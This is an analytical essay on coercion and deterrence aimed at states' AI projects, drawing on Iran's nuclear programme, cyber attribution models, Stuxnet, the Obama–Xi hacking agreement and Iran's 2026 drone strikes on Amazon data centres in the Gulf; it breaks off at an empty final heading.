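In the spring of 2025 President Trump gave Iran about two months to agree to new limits on its nuclear programme. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Francois Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Those plants were the centre of Iran's nuclear programme, so its loss of equipment was much more serious than Iraq's in 1981.

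EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel attacked. The uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, and by the IAEA's standard it would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much there is, what form it is in or where it is. Some may lie under rubble, and some may be in a tunnel or warehouse that nobody outside Iran knows about.

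The inspectors lost access in stages. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) said its staff were back in Iran and had visited many facilities that the attacks had not affected. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a resolution put to the agency's board in September, complains that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility since June. In the following quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

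Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

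Iran's intentions are even harder to establish. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But the leaders who took over after his death may not share his view. Keeping inspectors out would make sense if they had decided to build a bomb, but also if they feared that inspectors' findings would guide the next air raid. Iran cites security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

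By December 2026, the attacks had greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium but had not produced a verified agreement to stop. They had also left Iran's enemies knowing less about its nuclear programme than before. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poorer information makes a secret programme more attractive and an attack based on suspicion alone more likely. That combination is dangerous even if Iran has not decided to build a weapon.

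### Threats that leave no trace

Iraq's Osirak reactor and Iran's nuclear programme are well known because they were attacked. A government that considers building a bomb but drops the idea because it expects a hostile response may leave no record, so a list of known confrontations understates how effective threats are.

Nicholas Miller made this argument about sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He found that fewer countries started nuclear weapons programmes after new American laws made sanctions a credible response in the late 1970s, especially among countries that depended heavily on the United States. He also found that sanctions had rarely ended a programme already under way since then. This is unsurprising, because the states that went ahead despite the threat were mostly isolated and had less to lose.

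Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection and give up the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five go ahead, suffer sanctions and refuse to stop. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find no successes in five attempts, even though the threat of sanctions stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

The same argument could make any threat look successful, since most countries without a bomb never wanted one. Miller avoids counting all of them as successes by comparing countries before and after the American laws changed, and by comparing countries more and less dependent on the United States. He also examines South Korea and Taiwan, which had documented programmes that American pressure helped to end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty spread in the same decades, and other things changed too, so his estimate of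 the effect of sanctions is less certain than the selection problem he describes.

Miller's findings help explain why threats worked in some cases and not in others. Threats seem to work best before a programme starts, on governments that need something from the country making the threat. They have done much worse against hostile governments that have already invested money and prestige in a programme. This matches the distinction between deterrence and compellence, and it suggests that a threat against an AI project should come early.

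### How far the comparison with AI goes

The political lessons of these cases probably apply to AI, because they do not depend on the physics of the bomb. Scientists usually survive the loss of their equipment, and their government may give them more money afterwards. A state that has been attacked also learns what to hide. China and the United States do not protect each other as the United States protected South Korea, so neither can threaten to withdraw such protection. Washington has more leverage over the allies and partners that host data centres for American companies.

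The technical differences are larger. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh these materials and measure how far uranium is from weapons grade. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Governments can count chips, but nobody knows how many it would take to build superintelligence, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for any given result.

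Nuclear programmes also take longer than AI development. China's first nuclear test came almost ten years after Mao decided to build a bomb, so American officials had time to make mistakes, commission studies and change their minds. Robert Johnson considered a delay of four or five years a modest gain from an attack, but it would be a very long delay in AI, where forecasters now argue over differences of months.

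Nuclear technology can also be ambiguous, because the technology for producing nuclear energy is indistinguishable from the technology for building weapons, as Fuhrmann (2015) points out in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*. But a finished bomb or a test is unmistakable. When China exploded its first device, 11 of the 13 American stations equipped to detect its electromagnetic pulse did so. An AI system that can design its own successor may look just like one that writes software for customers, and no explosion would reveal that it had been built.

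AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA, which has a legal right to visit sites and decades of practice at measuring what it finds there. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, deterrence worked as long as the strong state had at least a 30% chance of discovering a secret programme. A spy agency might have a better chance than that of detecting a giant data centre, but a much worse chance of detecting a change in how a company uses it.

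But a strong state has less reason to attack a rival that has nuclear weapons, because it would lose more in the war. If it would lose 500 instead of 20, it would not attack even with proof of a programme. It might lose only 5 through quiet sabotage, however, and would then be willing to act on a 10% chance that a programme existed. The model therefore suggests that two nuclear powers would seldom bomb each other's AI projects but might often sabotage projects that were doing nothing forbidden.

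Ownership also matters, because private companies run the leading American AI projects, whereas Saddam could order his scientists to build a bomb and Taiwan's government could order a reactor closed. The American government may know less about the AI projects than their managers do. The White House could agree to a rival's demand in good faith and then discover that a company had already gone further than the agreement allowed. On the other hand, a weapons laboratory loses its purpose if it gives up the bomb, while an AI company that gives up only its riskiest research can go on selling its other products.

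## Threats in cyberspace

Two nuclear powers that would not dare to bomb each other's AI projects might still hack them, because a cyber operation can damage a project without killing anyone, and the victim may never find out who did it. Hacking is therefore a tempting way to slow a rival down, but it works poorly as a threat, since a threat must make clear what will happen and who will do it.

States hack to spy far more often than to destroy. Joseph Nye (2017) points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that a victim who finds hostile code may be unable to tell whether it is meant for spying or destruction. He wonders whether Russia and China wanted the United States to find the malware they reportedly planted in its power grid, as a warning. Chinese code found in an American AI company would be just as ambiguous. It could be there to copy the model weights or to ruin the next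 training run, and Washington could not read it as a threat without knowing which.

### Revealing a capability can destroy it

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once the other side understands them, with weapons like a new tank, which still work after the enemy has read about them. One example of a clandestine capability is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them.

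A secret cyber capability is hard to use as a threat. Edwards (2017) notes that states have an incentive to overstate their cyber abilities, so a rival that has seen no proof may suspect a bluff. But proof may show the rival what to fix. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

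Green and Long suggest that a state deciding what to reveal should consider whether it has other ways to do the same thing and how easily the rival could respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It had other sources, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was unlikely to change its procedures quickly. In a later study of peacetime competition, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long again find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they can duplicate it and the rival may struggle to counter it.

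Suppose a state has three independent ways to sabotage a rival's AI project, each with a 60% chance of ending it. Together they would succeed about 94% of the time. This just passes the 91% threshold for denial alone in the earlier example, provided the rival knows about all three and is almost certain that the state will use them. If the state demonstrates one and the rival blocks it, the other two have an 84% chance of success, which is too low to deter the rival even though it now believes the threat.

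An AI company is also a bad audience for a demonstration, because it employs some of the world's best software engineers and can change its systems much faster than the Soviet air defence forces could. A saboteur might try to show what it can do while hiding how. The United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that states can often reveal a capability while concealing how it works. Hiding the method would be harder inside a data centre, where the victim owns the equipment and can examine whatever failed.

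### Uncertain and temporary effects

Secrecy also has a military disadvantage. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Armed forces can rehearse cyberattacks on replicas of a rival's network, but Nye notes that a replica may not match the real network. The rival may also repair the targeted weakness before the attack, or recover quickly afterwards. An attacker therefore cannot be sure when the damage will occur, how far it will spread or how long it will last.

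An attack on Ukraine's electrical grid in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers, but only for three to six hours. The political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whom Nye quotes, observe that a small power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger or an accident during reconnaissance. A government that meant to send a warning therefore could not count on the other side to understand it.

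AI projects would probably recover from most cyberattacks as well. MIRI points out that a project's chips may be of several types and belong to several companies, so it would be hard to infect all of them with malicious code. Operators who noticed the code spreading could turn off the power.

### Attribution

Both sides in a contest over AI would need *attribution*, which means working out who carried out an attack. A state that sabotages a project to change its rival's plans must get the rival to connect the damage with the project, and the rival must know whom to punish to deter further sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can work without attribution, but that a threat to retaliate for sabotage cannot.

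First impressions of who carried out a cyberattack are often wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye nevertheless treats attribution as a matter of degree. A government can combine technical clues with reports from spies and other intelligence, and it may be sure enough to act even if its evidence would not satisfy a court. The attacker never knows how well its deception has worked.

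Convincing the public can be harder. When North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the American government did not at first fully explain how it knew who was responsible, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. Their doubts eased after a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source. A defender that wants its accusations believed therefore faces much the same dilemma as an attacker that wants its threats believed.

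*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) separates three kinds of error in detecting and attributing attacks. A *detection failure* occurs when the victim misses an attack. A *false alarm* occurs when the supposed victim sees an attack that never happened, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party. *Misidentification* means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

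In their model, several states might attack a defender, who then sees clues that point to one or another of them. Hitting back at the guilty state is worth y to the defender, while hitting an innocent one is worth y − 1. If b is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation has an expected value of by + (1 − b)(y − 1), or y − (1 − b). The defender therefore retaliates only if

b > 1 − y

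If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure. A potential attacker compares what it would gain with how much the attack would raise its risk of retaliation. It considers only the increase because the defender may punish it by mistake even if it doesn't attack.

When one country becomes more likely to launch cyberattacks, others can attack more safely, because the victim is less sure whom to blame. Suppose evidence pointing to China appears after 80% of Chinese attacks on American companies and 20% of Russian ones. If the two countries are equally likely to attack, the United States can be 80% sure that China is guilty, and it retaliates. If Russia becomes three times as likely to attack as China, the United States can be only 57% sure from the same evidence, and it holds back. China now faces less risk of retaliation, although its own abilities have not changed. Baliga and colleagues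 conclude that a government that watches only its most dangerous enemies may embolden the others, which may in turn embolden the most dangerous ones.

### When better attribution makes things worse

Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but not always. In one example, Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked it. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. At first, Iran detects two-thirds of each country's attacks. It always recognises the Israeli attacks it detects, but mistakes half of the Saudi ones for Israeli attacks. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, so it retaliates.

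Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops retaliating based on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. That makes evidence against Israel less reliable too, and Iran's confidence in it falls to about 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

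Even a clue that identifies an attacker with certainty can lead to more attacks. For example, the United States might discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but find it in just a quarter of their attacks. Americans may then doubt that North Korea is behind an attack without the code, even if they would have blamed North Korea before. In the model, North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

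Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, which could matter a great deal for AI because training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason. Suppose a rival sabotages 2% of a company's runs, and that 90% of those runs fail without explanation, along with 10% of the others. After an unexplained failure, the probability of sabotage would be only about 16%. If better engineering reduced unexplained failures in ordinary runs to 1%, that probability would rise to 65%. A company could therefore make retaliation more credible just by making its training more reliable.

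A government may also do better if it decides in advance how it will respond to an attack. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating aggressively when it is clear who attacked and holding back when it is not. Their model also suggests that adding a weaker weapon to its arsenal can be a mistake for a government, because when it is unsure who attacked, it will be tempted to use that weapon instead of a stronger one.

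All of this assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. The United States might be certain that China had sabotaged an AI project and still decide that retaliation was too dangerous. Attribution would then make little difference.

In a contest between the United States and China, each would suspect the other first, because few other governments have both the motive and the skill to sabotage a frontier AI project. That makes attribution easier, but it also makes a *false-flag operation*, in which one attacker poses as another, more attractive to third parties. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive and easy to identify. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted to set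 the two powers against each other could similarly use Chinese addresses to attack an American AI company.

### Does deterrence fit cyberspace?

Nye thinks people see cyber deterrence as hopeless mainly because they compare it with nuclear deterrence, which has to work every time. He compares it with deterring crime, where partial success is worth having, and describes four ways to discourage attacks.

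One way to deter cyberattacks is to threaten punishment, which need not involve computers. Officials can respond to an attack with diplomatic protests, sanctions or military force. In the debate over cyber deterrence, denial means defending a network or making it quick to recover, so that attackers waste their effort. An AI company that keeps spare copies of its work is using denial against sabotage, whereas in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction the saboteurs threaten denial. Defences also work against attackers whom nobody can identify.

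Nye's third route is *entanglement*, which discourages an attack because the attacker would suffer from the damage too. A Chinese attack on the American power grid, for example, would hurt an economy that China trades with. Entanglement does little to restrain North Korea, which has few such ties. In AI, it might restrain the Chinese government as long as Chinese companies learn from American models. This restraint would weaken as those companies became more independent, or if Beijing feared American superintelligence more than it valued American technology.

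The last means of deterrence Nye discusses is norms, which work by damaging an attacker's reputation. He doubts that governments could ban cyber weapons, because the same program can be harmless or destructive depending on who uses it, and nobody could verify that a state had none. He sees more promise in placing certain targets off limits. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from the main cyber powers focused on restraining attacks on some civilian targets. Such a norm might cover data centres, since many also serve ordinary businesses, and that would complicate mutual threats of sabotage.

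Some scholars would count only punishment and denial as deterrence. Nye regards this as a dispute over terminology, but his broad definition makes his view hard to test. If states rarely attack each other's power grids, almost any reason for their restraint can count as a success for one of his four means of deterrence.

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) rejects deterrence as the basis for American strategy. Fischerkeller (2017) explains in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that deterrence tries to keep opponents apart by threatening force if they make contact. Armies can stay on their own side of a border, but networks connect everyone, so hostile contact never stops. Hackers who conceal their identity have repeatedly gained from aggression, while states that waited to respond lost ground. Fischerkeller and Harknett want the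 United States to operate continuously in cyberspace, disrupting opponents and gradually showing them what it will tolerate.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. According to The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, this doctrine of "persistent engagement" is also meant to reinforce deterrence by increasing the resources that attacks require. The two camps also tend to have different attacks in mind. Nye cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence works against the gravest cyberattacks and usually fails against the rest. The record so far fits this view, since theft and disruption are constant but no state has shut down a large part of the American power grid.

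Sabotage of an AI project would fall somewhere between routine hacking and an attack on national survival. Under the laws of war, whether a cyber operation counts as an armed attack depends on its consequences, and the sabotage might kill nobody and destroy nothing. Yet the project might be the most important one its government has. Each side would probably keep sabotaging the other's projects if officials treated it as routine hacking, but threats of severe retaliation might deter it if they treated it as an attack on national survival. Neither government has said publicly which view it would take.

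### How often cyber coercion works

Hacking has a poor record of making governments change their policies. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018) reports that fewer than 5% of coercive cyber operations have achieved their aims. By the counts Pauly collected, American threats of all kinds have succeeded 18% to 31% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different states and use different counting methods. Successful cyber threats may also leave no public trace, just as a government may quietly give up a nuclear programme. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that hacking is one of the weaker ways to coerce a state.

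In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) agree that cyber coercion works badly but object to judging it in isolation, since bombing and sanctions often fail too. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some analysts predicted that cyberattacks might frighten Kyiv into concessions. Lonergan and Poznansky think this expected more from a fragile tool than more powerful ones usually deliver.

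Leaders may turn to hacking largely because it lets them act without much risk of escalation. This weakens cyber threats, because a rival that sees a government choose an easy and safe option may conclude that the government is unwilling to make the sacrifices that stronger action would require.

In *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021), Lonergan argued that punishment strategies borrowed from nuclear deterrence suit cyberspace badly and that denial is a better approach. For AI, this advice is more useful to a project's owner than to its would-be saboteurs. A company can improve its defences without revealing a secret weapon, identifying an attacker or persuading anyone that its government is willing to fight.

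Russian interference in the 2016 American election shows how hard it can be to tell, even afterwards, whether a threat over cyber operations worked. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September, and Washington sent another warning over a special hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking then seemed to slow down. The administration said deterrence had succeeded, while critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

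### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant over more than a year. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm, which had spread to computers around the world but would do damage only in conditions like those at Natanz.

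Nye says Stuxnet destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. MIRI's figure implies that this was 11% of the machines within reach. If so, about 8,000 others survived. The attack delayed enrichment, but nobody can say exactly how long the delay was without knowing how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded. It did not end the programme, since Iran was still enriching uranium when it accepted limits in 2015.

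Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to stop either. While the worm remained secret, Iranian leaders did not know they were under attack, and its creators made no demand. After its discovery, they had a reason to improve their defences and retaliate. Some analysts believe Iran was behind attacks that disrupted American banks in 2012 and 2013, and many blamed it for the destruction of some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. At most, Stuxnet gave sanctions and diplomacy more time to work.

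A similar result would do little to stop an AI project. If a company lost 11% of its chips and could not replace them, a year-long training programme would take about six weeks longer, assuming its speed depends only on the number of chips. Six weeks might decide a very close race, but the delay would hardly convince a government that the project was hopeless.

### The Obama–Xi agreement

The United States had more success in 2015 when it threatened China with sanctions over hacking. For years American officials had complained that Chinese hackers stole trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. Washington said it spied for political and military purposes but not to help its own firms, a distinction Beijing rejected.

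In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing intellectual property. This initially seemed to backfire, because China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 American officials signaled that they were considering sanctions. On 25 September Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so.

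Nye thinks the threat changed China's stated policy and perhaps its behaviour. He cites an April 2016 Financial Times report that Chinese hacking of American companies had declined. Sceptics answered that some theft continued, and known intrusions could also have fallen because the hackers had become better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement, so any restraint seems to have lasted about three years at most.

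Even three years of partial restraint would be a better result than most cyber coercion achieves. One reason is that the threat was economic, so Washington could make it openly without revealing a secret capability. Washington also asked for something specific, and Xi could agree without admitting that China had done anything wrong. Finally, American companies could watch their own networks for signs that the theft was continuing.

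A demand to stop an intelligence recursion would lack the last of these advantages, because the evidence would be inside the rival's data centres. Complying would also require the rival to give up far more than some commercial espionage. The agreement itself would offer AI companies limited protection. A model that can write software and find weaknesses in enemy networks is valuable to both businesses and armies, so China could describe stealing its weights as ordinary military spying.

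### How AI is changing cyber threats

AI models can now find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and companies use similar models to find and repair the flaws first. A saboteur may therefore lose a hidden capability even if it has never revealed it. If a way into a rival's network has a 5% chance of disappearing each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If faster repairs raise the monthly risk to 20%, the chance of lasting a year falls to 7%.

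This partly changes the argument for secrecy. A state gives up less by demonstrating a capability that it will probably lose within months, and AI may help it find a replacement. By Green and Long's first test, more states should then be willing to reveal what they can do. But a demonstration from months ago would be weak evidence that the state could still sabotage the project, so it would have to repeat its demonstrations. A rival might see these as a series of attacks.

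Faster patching will not close every route into a network. An article in War on the Rocks notes that most cyberattacks do not rely on *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers. A senior official at US Cyber Command told Nye that almost every serious intrusion into American military networks had involved human error. Careless or disloyal employees will remain a problem for AI companies even if their software becomes much more secure.

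AI could make cyberattacks harder or easier to attribute, and the overall effect is hard to predict. Investigators look for clues in the language and style of malicious code, and attackers could use AI to remove those clues or imitate another country's hackers. AI also puts capable attacks within reach of more groups, which gives experienced attackers more suspects to hide among. Investigators can also use AI to search far more evidence than people could read. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, this would help deterrence if it identified culprits correctly or reduced false alarms, but could weaken deterrence if it detected many more attacks of unknown origin.

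The country with the best AI gains an advantage in cyber attack and defence. If Chinese models stay behind on cyber tasks, as Kimi K3 was in 2026, American companies will have better tools to defend their projects than Chinese hackers have to attack them. The hackers could narrow this gap by stealing or renting access to American models.

An intelligence recursion would make this problem worse for a state that relies on hacking. The owner could use each new generation of AI to secure the project, so the threat of cyber sabotage might weaken just as the rival most wanted to use it. The rival would have a reason to attack early, while it still had access, or to threaten force against buildings and power supplies, which software updates cannot protect.

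## Physical threats to data centres: the Gulf in 2026

In 2026 Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, threatened other technology companies, and warned of more attacks if the United States resumed the war. The campaign is the best evidence so far of what attacks on data centres can destroy and how their owners respond, although Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

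### The strikes of 1 March

On 1 March, the day after the second American and Israeli war against Iran began, Iranian drones attacked facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations.

Accounts differ on how many data centres the drones hit. AWS at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire at one site, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that drones or missiles had struck three. The most precise account is an AWS statement of 2 March, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). It says that drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global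 Digital Infrastructure* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris, which is consistent with a nearby strike. Amazon could inspect the buildings, so its count of two direct hits and one near miss is the best one.

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn reports failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

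AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, which are separate enough that an ordinary fire or flood should not disable two at once. The UAE region has three, and the attack disrupted two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once. An enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit another, so the failures are not independent. If they were, and each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least two failing that year would be only about 0.03%.

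Repairs took much longer than a typical recovery from a cyberattack. On 30 April AWS said it expected them to take several more months. It had already waived its March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and it suspended billing during the repairs (*Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*, 2026). In September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). By then, however, Iran had attacked Bahrain again.

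### Target lists and later attacks

After the March strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of targets that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, considered legitimate. According to RUSI, the list included facilities of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (CNN, in Egypt Independent, 2026) puts the number of targets at 29. The Emirati AI company G42 was one of two non-American firms listed (Responsible Statecraft, *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*, 2026).

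The list also put pressure on Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi that is part of a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, names OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle as participants. At least two of these companies were on Iran's list.

At the beginning of April the Guard threatened American technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. A day later, a strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The Guard said it was responding to assassinations that had continued despite its warning (Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). It also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai's media office called this false (China Daily, 2026). Iran wanted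 to look dangerous and Dubai wanted to look safe, so both had reasons to mislead.

A truce followed, but President Trump declared it over in July. On 21 July the Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, which CNBC could not verify at the time (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, a report reposted by SeekAndFind, 2026). Independent satellite images later showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar (OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). The images support the claim of a strike but do not prove that the missiles destroyed everything inside. Iran claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain three days later (L'Orient Today, *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait*, 2026).

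The United States attacked a data centre too. By early August the two countries had hit at least five in the region, including one belonging to a bank in Tehran, according to 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Fighting had paused again by late November, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would target American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States resumed military action. He predicted that this would cause an American economic crisis worse than the one in 1929, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*.

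Rezaei's warning is a deterrent threat. Iran's earlier attacks make a strike credible, but the predicted crisis is much less credible. The $150 million in charges that Amazon waived for March is less than 0.4% of the $42.2 billion AWS earned in the second quarter of 2026, although rebuilding will add to the cost. The red line is also unclear, because Iran already regards the continuing American naval blockade as an act of war.

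### What was Iran trying to change?

Some of the attacks were acts of revenge, which did not require the other side to change its behaviour. The Guard described the July strike as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). In April, by contrast, Iran had made its threat conditional by demanding an end to assassinations. But the American and Israeli governments, which could have met the demand, did not own the threatened data centres. Amazon, its customers and the Gulf states suffered much of the harm.

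Iran may also have hoped that these losses would make others press Washington to end the war. According to Responsible Statecraft, Gulf governments had privately expressed concern about the war despite hosting American bases. But Iran was also attacking refineries and tourist sites, and it had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil export route. According to Soliman's figures, 403 Iranian missiles and drones had got through by 6 May. Only a few hit data centres, so nobody can tell how much those strikes contributed to the truce.

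Iran may also have wanted to disrupt military computing. Its Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to identify the role of data centres in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". American forces use AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn found no public evidence of whether the strikes affected them. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether these sites handled military work. Cloud companies can move such work elsewhere, so Iranian planners could not have counted on a military effect.

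Military use also gave Iran a legal argument for the strikes. RUSI explains that a data centre serving both civilians and armed forces can be a lawful target only under certain conditions, including that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker would struggle to judge this, because cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs.

Discouraging investment is the motive closest to shaping another state's plans for AI. RUSI considers it plausible that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for technology companies, and Soliman believes the strikes were meant to create hesitation about AI projects there. The projects also tied Gulf states more closely to Washington. G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei to obtain American chips.

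Iran's statements linked the attacks to assassinations, air strikes and Amazon's military work. Iran did not offer to spare the UAE in exchange for cancelling Stargate. If Iran wanted the Emirati government to build less AI infrastructure, it never made clear how much less would be enough.

### How companies and Gulf governments responded

AWS said in September that most customers of its damaged data centres had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It promised to replace the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date. A security researcher quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) said that keeping copies in a distant region is the cheapest way to protect data. Distant copies cost more than nearby ones, but they would have saved data that Amazon could not recover.

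Putting data centres underground would protect the equipment too, and the UAE is considering it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The owner of an American bunker company told Jones that building underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. He estimated that an underground concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers.

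That is affordable in an industry where a gigawatt of computing costs $30–50 billion, by Soliman's estimate. The delay may matter more. The bunker builder thinks an underground data centre would take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary one. It would also be harder to cool and expand, and any equipment left on the surface would still be exposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes that destroying some of a data centre's chillers can take it fully offline.

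Soliman writes that Gulf states could improve air defence by placing dedicated defences around large data centres, or by protecting them through the same national systems that cover cities and military bases. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. He concludes from these figures, which imply defensive success rates of about 93% and 95%, that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

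A defence that works well for a whole country can still fail to protect a single valuable site. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through and Iran sends 20 at the same data centre, the chance that at least one arrives is about 64%. With 50 drones, it is 92%. These figures assume that each drone's chance is independent, and one hit might do little damage.

Private companies also have to insure what they build. Egypt Independent reports that premiums are rising sharply, that some insurers will not accept certain risks, and that some clients are reconsidering their projects. Suppose a $10 billion data centre has a 2% chance each year of losing half its value in an attack. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not an attack happens. A company that must justify its spending to shareholders might prefer to build elsewhere.

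### Did the pressure fail?

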